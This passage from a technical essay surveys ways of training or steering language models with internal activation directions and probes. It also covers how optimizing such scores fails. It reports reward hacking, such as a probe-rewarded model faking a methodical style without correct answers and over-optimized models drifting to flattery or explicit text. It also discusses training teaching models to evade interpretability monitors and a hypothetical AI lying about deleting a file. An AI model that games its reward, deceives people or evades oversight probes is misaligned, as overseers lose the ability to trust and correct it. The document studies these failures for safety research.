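Steering is the simplest way to make a direction control behaviour, though it involves no training. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for ten of Schwartz's values in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, using a method they call ConVA.

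They first had to stop the direction from picking up the wrong thing. When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts that did and didn't express the value "security", words like "digital" and "financial" appeared mostly in the positive texts. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value in the same situation. About 100 such pairs were enough to train a linear probe for each value. Its output is

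P = σ(w·e + b)

where e is the activation. ConVA then adds the smallest push along w that raises P to a chosen threshold P₀. If v is w scaled to length 1, the size of the push is

ε = (σ⁻¹(P₀) − w·e − b) / (w·v)

and if P already exceeds the threshold, ConVA adds nothing. A separate classifier acts as a gate, so that steering happens only when the prompt concerns values.

Three human judges found that ConVA made Llama-2-7b-chat prioritize the intended value in 79–87% of answers, compared with 47–52% for ordinary difference-of-means steering and 30–43% for prompting. ConVA also worked when the prompt told the model to violate the value. In AxBench, probe directions had been among the worst for steering. ConVA's advantage may come from adjusting the push for each token and applying it at many layers.

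The gate was essential for preserving the model's accuracy. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 0.476 without steering, 0.455 with gated steering and 0.272 with ungated steering. Guessing would score about 0.25. A gate like this is a poor fit for value anchoring, because an AI's values should also apply in situations that nobody has labelled as being about values. For example, an AI that deletes a customer's file during a programming task has to decide whether to admit it.

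As in the two-dimensional example with four answers, a push along w can reach the desired probe score but end far from any real example. ConVA's output is fluent, which suggests that its pushes don't usually go badly wrong, but the formula for ε guarantees only the probe score. Jin and colleagues also found that security and self-direction, which Schwartz's theory treats as opposed, had similar directions in the model, so pushing towards one might also push towards the other.

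### Rewarding the read-out

Training on the read-out changes the model itself, so nobody has to keep steering it. Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, used this approach to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT in five steps:

1. The model wrote long answers to questions in fields such as history, law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the factual claims and labelled each as supported or not.
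2. Two probes learned to imitate these labels. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates whether a claim is false, with an AUROC of 0.94.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and wrote a short passage doing so. One such passage corrected the claim that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles to 7.
4. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. Each had an AUROC of 0.88.
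5. That estimate became the reward for reinforcement learning, multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

The probes use an attention mechanism to weight tokens, so they are slightly more complex than a single direction. During training, they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. To raise its reward, the new model therefore has to write text that the frozen copy represents as a good correction. It can't do so by rearranging its own activations, as Goodfire's summary of the research, *Features as Rewards*, explains.

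The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections each time and using the probes to help choose among them. With the same monitoring probes and its own corrections inserted, the original model already produced about 31% fewer hallucinations, so training on the reward accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

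The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so vaguer answers do not explain the result. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed. Using probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps of training, while having Gemini check every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the model could have learned to give answers that Gemini wrongly accepted. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

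The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to select corrections, the success rate was nearly the same whether the probes ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour is easier for a model than changing its representations. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it, because changing the model's representations would not have increased its reward. The result also comes from a single run of about 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization might change it.

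Another of their results is encouraging for anchoring. They generated up to 256 corrections for each false claim and picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma graded without them. Still, the result suggests that a model's activations can yield better judgements than prompting it for a grade.

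### Building preference pairs

Researchers can also use a probe to choose the examples for preference training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no prior alignment training. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's replies to toxic online comments, using labels from a text classifier. The model then generated five replies to each of 10,000 new comments. For each comment, they used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred example and the reply with the highest score as the rejected one.

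They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its loss is the reward model's pairwise loss with r replaced by

β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The probe doesn't appear in this loss, because its work is finished once it has chosen the pairs.

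In a second experiment, the probe did appear in the loss. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added a penalty:

L = L(text) + λ × P(toxic)

where P(toxic) is the probe's estimate from the activations of the model in training. Here the model could reduce the penalty by changing its activations without writing anything less toxic.

The table shows how often the trained models' replies were toxic and how well three kinds of probe detected toxicity after training. Held-out probes were not used in training, and retrained probes were fitted to the trained model's activations. Before training, 22–23% of replies were toxic.

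| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, text classifier picks the pairs | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
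| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With DPO, the probes used to pick the pairs remained accurate. Surprisingly, probes did worse when the text classifier was used to pick the pairs, although that training involved no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferring replies by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects. This is hard to reconcile with a loss that doesn't include the probe. The result could also be due to chance, since they ran each condition once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, where the gap between 11% and 15% is four replies.

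The penalty made the probe used in training slightly worse at detecting toxicity. That probe scored 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, while a retrained probe scored 0.973. The model still represented toxicity, but along a somewhat different direction. This is a minor problem for monitoring, because developers can retrain the probe. It is more serious for anchoring, which would keep the model's values tied to the original direction while the concept moved. The penalty also achieved little, and in a separate comparison, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 produced no consistent improvement.

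It isn't clear which direction should count as the toxicity direction. The ten probes were trained on different samples of the same data and all detected toxicity, but the average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.25.

### Choosing the direction in advance

The three methods so far start from a direction researchers found in a trained model. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) choose the direction first and train the network to represent the concept along it. Value anchoring, despite the similar name, uses a concept the model has already learned.

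Their method adds a term to the loss for a few labelled examples of the concept:

1 − z·v

where z is the example's activation and v the chosen direction, both of length 1. The term is 0 when the two point the same way and 2 when they are opposite. A further term keeps unrelated examples from crowding together.

They tested it on tiny networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They assigned red to the first number, using labels for about 83 of 96,000 training examples. When they later removed that number from the activations, the network could no longer reproduce red but reproduced lime, purple and grey perfectly. Permanently deleting the weights for that number also left the network unable to reproduce cyan, the opposite of red, which it had placed at the other end of the same axis. Keeping cyan required another training term that pushed every colour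 except red off the axis. These results come from the best of 60 networks, chosen partly for how selectively the removal worked.

Fraser hypothesizes that the method would also work for language models if developers labelled a small sample of malicious text, for example, and applied the extra term from the start of training. Developers would then know where the concept was in each new model without searching for it. But the labels would still determine what the direction represented, so labels that mixed approval with pleasantness would probably put both on the chosen axis. The method also doesn't make a network pursue a concept, so developers would still need one of the other three methods, or something like them, to connect the direction to behaviour.

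### Narrower targets than approval

Factuality and toxicity are much narrower targets than approval, and researchers had an outside check on what the probe had learned about each. Gemini could look up how many World Series titles Babe Ruth won, and a text classifier can recognise most insults. The answers depended little on whose judgement the researchers used. No comparable check exists for whether a patient will, after reflection, approve of how a doctor delivered a diagnosis. The labels for approval would have to come from people's ratings, which favour confident answers and neat formatting and differ between groups.

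These successes are therefore evidence that training on an internal read-out can work when the read-out is accurate and researchers can verify it. They are much weaker evidence that it can work for a target that combines many qualities. Prasad and colleagues hope to apply their method to sycophancy next, which would be a closer test because people often approve of being flattered.

### Rewards with named parts

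If approval has many parts, one response is to separate them before training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. Each item covers one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores an answer on every item in use, and the reward is a weighted sum:

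r = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + …

This is a linear function, like the one in an ordinary reward model, but every coordinate has a name. Gaebler and colleagues used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they planned to adjust. They fitted the starting weights to rankings made by a language model guided by the constitution. They then changed selected weights, chose the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers.

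Because the weights were named, the researchers could see that the fitted weight on sycophancy for Gemma 3 12B was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. An ordinary reward model would have hidden this problem. To measure sycophancy, they had models rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. Penalizing sycophancy made the two ratings much closer in all three models they trained. The improvement extended to arguments, though they had trained only on poems and mathematical solutions.

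A grader can't score sycophancy from the answer alone, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The grader therefore compares the answer with new ones that the model gives when the prompt omits that opinion. The same comparison could help test an approval direction. If changing only the user's opinion to match the answer raises the direction's read-out, the direction partly represents agreement.

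The rubric also reduced the effect of biased labels. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the labels for a job-recommendation task, models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards mostly did not. The rubric records whether an answer treats people differently by gender but not which gender it favours, so the reward could encode little of the stereotype.

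Separate weights don't remove conflicts between the parts. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and a developer still had to choose the balance. The method also doesn't use the model's activations, so it loses the main advantage of anchoring, which is that it draws on the model's own learned concept of approval. A developer could combine the two by training a probe for each item and weighting the probes by hand. That would make the reward easier to inspect, but it would share the rubric's main limitation, which is that training can still reward an unlisted behaviour that tends to accompany the listed ones. The sycophancy weight was visible only because someone had written an item for sycophancy.

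## What happens when the direction is optimized

Selecting or training for a high score favours answers that people approve of, but it also favours answers that the score overrates. Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example, because it doesn't change the model. A developer has the model write n answers to the same request and keeps the one with the highest score.

### How much of a selected gain is real

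Suppose an answer's score S is the sum of true approval A and an error Z:

S = A + Z

Suppose also that A and Z are independent, average 0 and follow bell curves. Among answers with a score of s, the average approval is then

s × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula. If the two variances are equal, half of the score is real, so an answer that scores 4 has an average approval of 2. This case needs no algebra, because A and Z then have the same distribution and each supplies half of the total on average. If the error's variance is nine times larger, only a tenth of the score is real.

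With equal variances, the developer loses half the apparent gain but still gets about 71% of the approval that a perfect score would give. Harder selection always increases approval.

The outcome is very different if huge errors are fairly common. Suppose the error exceeds 10 for one answer in 100 and exceeds 100 for one answer in 10,000. In general,

P(Z > t) = 1/t²

for any t of 1 or more. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. An answer that scores 100 might have an approval of 2 and an error of 98, or an approval of 0 and an error of 100. Under a bell curve with a spread of 1, the smaller error would be astronomically more likely. Here it is only about 6% more likely, so the high score is almost no evidence of approval. For large s, the average approval works out at about 3/s.

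The table shows the chosen answer's average approval in both cases, when approval has a spread of 1 and a random answer has an average approval of 0.

| Answers to choose from | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 |

When the error in the score is heavy-tailed, choosing the highest-scoring of a million answers is barely better than picking one at random, and much worse than choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred.

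### Why a limit on change may not help

Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

As in the DPO loss, π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the new and original models give to answer y. The average is over the new model's answers. If every answer the new model gives is ten times as likely as it was under the original model, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

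Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that loosening the penalty for drifting from the original model lets approval rise without limit when the error in the score is light-tailed, as in a bell curve. With heavy-tailed error, some models earn an arbitrarily high score even though people approve of their answers no more than the original model's.

For example, with the invented error above, the original model gives an answer with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million attempts. Suppose training raises this to once in 100 and leaves the other 99 answers as they were. The average score goes up by about 200, but the KL is only 0.13, which is less than the KL from picking the better of two answers.

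Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that later sources of reward may differ. If the model first scales its activations to a fixed length, the score from a linear read-out has a maximum, which gives some protection. But a bounded error can still do harm if its largest values exceed the largest real differences in approval.

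### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against a reward model can make answers worse. Errors that followed a bell curve would only waste part of the gain. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the small reward models and checked the answers with the large one.

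The large model's score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement according to the large model, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives an improvement that peaks at 1.25 when the developer chooses from about 1,400 answers and returns to 0 at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

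Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in α mainly to ordinary noise, which wastes part of the gain. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the small reward model had learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their settings.

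The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. This leaves out a major source of error, because the large model may itself reward flattery. The GPT-3 models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. Using a probe to pick pairs for DPO, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity, may therefore still lead to over-optimization.

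Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In an idealized model where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the limit is about 3.3, and raising K above 5.3 doesn't raise it any further. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 4.5.

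They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, smaller models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. In practice, K should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization.

The proof assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about what people approve of. Value anchoring rests on the hypothesis that this is false, because a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of praise and blame. If the hypothesis is right, a direction fitted to a few hundred labels might withstand more optimization than the formula predicts. Testing this would require building an ordinary reward model and an anchored direction from the same labels, optimizing against each, and comparing the results.

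### Three cases of a score pushed to its extreme

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a coding mistake that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent, and the paper calls the result "maximally bad output".

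Flipping the sign of an approval direction turns it into a disapproval direction. This matters most for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. Checking a few obvious examples is enough to catch a complete reversal, but mistaken labels in one part of the data are harder to notice and can spread.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs from a single subject, with the harmful answer marked as better. After training on financial pairs, a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B preferred the harmful answer in at least 90% of new pairs in each of the eight subjects tested, including medicine, law and safety at home. Language models trained on the same financial pairs with DPO favoured the harmful answer in 60–80% of pairs, though those based on Qwen3-8B still favoured the harmless one on average. The measures differ because a reward model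 scores answers directly, while a language model's preference has to be inferred from probabilities. The spread to other subjects suggests that the reward model reused a broad distinction between harmful and harmless answers, with the sign reversed. Anchoring needs such a distinction, but its breadth also means that an error in one subject can affect all the others.

The second case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, retold in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever story it was given to continue, the model ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot led there fairly naturally, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

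People do find weddings happy, so the reward model was correct to rate them as positive. It probably did so with more confidence than for other happy events, and training pushed the language model toward the topic where that confidence was highest. The account is second-hand and the prompts all came from a fiction dataset, but it shows what a direction for pleasantness might reward if it were the only objective. A model trained on approval in the same way might steer every conversation toward something everyone approves of.

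The last case involved no training. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann examined an open preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to split its activations into features, then removed features one at a time to see how the score changed. A thank-you followed by "No problem!" raised the score, as did conceding that the user was right. Admitting ignorance and including web addresses lowered it.

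Riggs then combined favoured features by hand into an answer that scored highly but wasn't good. The features explained only part of the differences in score, and many other features seemed to reward useful qualities such as staying on topic. Still, if a person can assemble such an answer from a list of features, a training process that tries millions of answers can probably find one too.

### A correctness probe as the reward

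All these scores came from separate reward models. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, instead tested a probe on a model's own activations. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A short program, the verifier, can check any answer exactly.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the verifier's verdicts and fitted a linear probe to predict, at the end of the model's reasoning, whether its answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.982. As long as nobody trained on it, the probe was also useful for choosing among 16 answers, which raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

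They then made the probe's estimate the only reward and trained for 100 steps. The estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the verifier's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two moved roughly together for the first 30 steps, so a developer who stopped checking then would have missed the problem. In a second run, which started from a version of the model that the probe had not been trained on, they diverged almost immediately.

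The probe had learned from solutions in which a methodical style often accompanied correct arithmetic. The second run produced that style without the correct arithmetic. All of its answers contained at least three marks of step-by-step reasoning, such as stock phrases, compared with 15% under ordinary training, and the link between these marks and correctness almost disappeared.

Yeung and Ramaswamy compared several other ways of using the probe:

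| Role of the probe | Reward | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole reward | Probe | Verifier score fell from 0.57 to 0.32 |
| Multiplier | Verifier × probe | First answer correct 61.1% of the time, against 58.3% with the verifier alone |
| Filter that keeps 4 of every 8 attempts | Verifier | First answer correct 59.8% of the time |
| Baseline that reduces noise in training | Verifier | Safe in theory, but not run |
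| Choosing among finished answers | No training | 12.1 points more accurate than a single answer |

The multiplier is safe because the verifier gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so even a perfect probe score can't produce a high reward. The small gains in the second and third rows are not statistically significant under a stricter analysis, but neither design caused a collapse.

Every safe training method kept the verifier, but no verifier exists for approval. The nearest substitute would be a person's considered judgement of each answer, and the direction was meant to reduce the number of such judgements needed. Choosing among n finished answers needs no verifier, but it is also a form of selection, so it is safe only while n is modest.

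The project also reports that the probe's direction began to influence the model's accuracy once training had rewarded that direction. The evidence is weak, because the main result is a gap of 8 percentage points between steering with the probe and steering in a random direction, on about 97 problems, and chance often produces a gap that large. When the steering was twice as strong, the gap was 5 points the other way.

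The collapse is far too large to be due to chance, but it was observed in one very small model, on one task, with one training algorithm. Prasad and colleagues had a better result when they rewarded corrections of false claims, using a larger model and a reward that also depended on legibility and relevance. So a probe reward doesn't always fail, but a high AUROC before training isn't enough to tell whether it will.

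### The dispute over training on internal signals

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known arguments against rewarding a model for its internal signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named this "The Most Forbidden Technique" because it can teach a model to evade the interpretability tools that developers need to learn when it is misbehaving.

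Anchoring would suffer both because the model would no longer be pursuing approval and because the direction that might have revealed this would indicate success.

Byrnes agrees with both writers about straightforward training of language models, but not about every possible system. On Byrnes's account, the human brain already does something similar. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so their reward must depend on a read-out of their own beliefs. The reward has no direct way to distort those beliefs, because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, using prediction errors for beliefs and reward for desires.

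Byrnes soon corrected this, noting that reward can still strengthen a bad plan the read-out misses, though it can't create one from nothing. People's kindness also fails in many ordinary situations, so Byrnes considers the brain's arrangement worth studying but not a solution.

Language models store what they believe and what they pursue in the same weights, so the defence doesn't apply to them as they are. One reader suggested letting the reward change only the weights responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such weights or could be built to have them. *Features as Rewards* achieves part of the separation more simply by running its probes on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations the reward can't change.

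Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a broader case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on a model's outputs but forbid those based on its activations. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may even be easier to specify using activations. Training tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool if behaving well is easier than fooling it.

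The main objection in the discussion of Nanda's post is that developers need a check they haven't trained on. They can still examine the activations after training on behaviour, but they have no deeper level to examine after training on the activations. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many tools, and that spoiling one probe may leave others intact. Another argument in the discussion is that developers have used reward models, which are essentially probes, for years without obvious harm to interpretability. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary reward model reads its own activations, not those of the model being trained.

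The argument resumed in July 2026, after Goodfire announced a training platform that can use probes as rewards. By then, the more careful defenders were asking when such training is acceptable. Their most important condition is that developers keep a separate measure of good behaviour out of training, one that doesn't miss the same failures as the training signal. They also prefer to use the probe only to set how strongly training reinforces a finished answer, because adding the probe to the loss and adjusting the activations directly to satisfy it puts far more pressure on the representation. Their last condition is that the model can easily find an honest way to score well on the task.

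Correcting factual claims meets the last condition fairly well, since a model can often admit a mistake, but approval meets it less well. If a customer's file is gone, for example, an honest answer may never please the customer as much as a convincing lie. Training on a direction that mixes approval with pleasantness would then give the model no easy way to score well honestly. An independent measure is also hard to get, because another approval probe fitted to the same ratings would share the first one's mistakes. The check would have to come from people who had time to investigate what the model did.

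### Matching the remedy to the cause

A score can rise while approval falls for three reasons. Developers can tell them apart by collecting people's considered judgements of some answers from before and after training. They can then compare those judgements with read-outs from the trained model and from a frozen copy of the original.

| Cause | What the comparison shows | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
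| The direction is wrong | It misranks ordinary answers even before training | Examples that separate approval from its usual companions |
| The answers are unfamiliar | The frozen copy is right about old answers and wrong about new ones | Less optimization, and fresh judgements of new answers |
| The representation has moved | The frozen copy is right about new answers and the trained model is wrong about the same ones | Reading the score from the frozen copy |

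A wrong direction can still have good average accuracy, because the answers it misranks may be rare until training makes them more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that a set of superficial features correlated on average at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models rewarded qualities that people, if anything, slightly disliked. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports a similar weakness in probes for sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance. Their AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when the researchers removed the text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the prompt.

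The remedy for such a direction is to train on pairs in which people prefer the response with less of the misleading feature, since more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the error. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extra training on such pairs reduced the average mismatch with people's preferences by 6.9%, a modest improvement. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest a version for their probe, rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in the same neutral style, but they didn't try it. For approval, the two-by-two design with true diagnoses and flattery provides such pairs.

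Unfamiliar answers are a problem even for a direction that passes these tests, because training keeps producing text that nobody labelled. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* finds that reward models often give contradictory results even when only the wording of an answer changes and its meaning stays the same. A change of persona can have a larger effect. Under an evil persona, the preference vector in Gemma scored harmful responses above harmless ones.

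Stopping early limits how far the answers can drift. Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh feedback should add. If developers split reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model on new judgements before each, the final improvement grows by

β × d × log k

With the invented values from before and a total distance of d = 5, four rounds would raise the improvement from about 3.4 to 4.8. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. The benefit of adding rounds must also run out at some point, and fresh judgements don't correct for noise or for raters who like being flattered.

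A representation that moves during training is a danger only when the score comes from the model being trained. Wehner and Fritz saw signs of this movement both when the loss included a toxicity probe and in a run without a probe, so developers should check for it after any substantial training.

Reading from a frozen copy prevents this, but the copy's representation of approval stays fixed, while the model in training may come to understand people better or face situations that the copy can't interpret. Developers could replace the copy and refit the direction during training, which would also help with unfamiliar answers. Nanda warns, however, that repeatedly retraining a probe during training puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe. A sensible compromise might be to refit the direction only between training runs, using new human judgements, and to keep another set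 of judgements that no run trains on.
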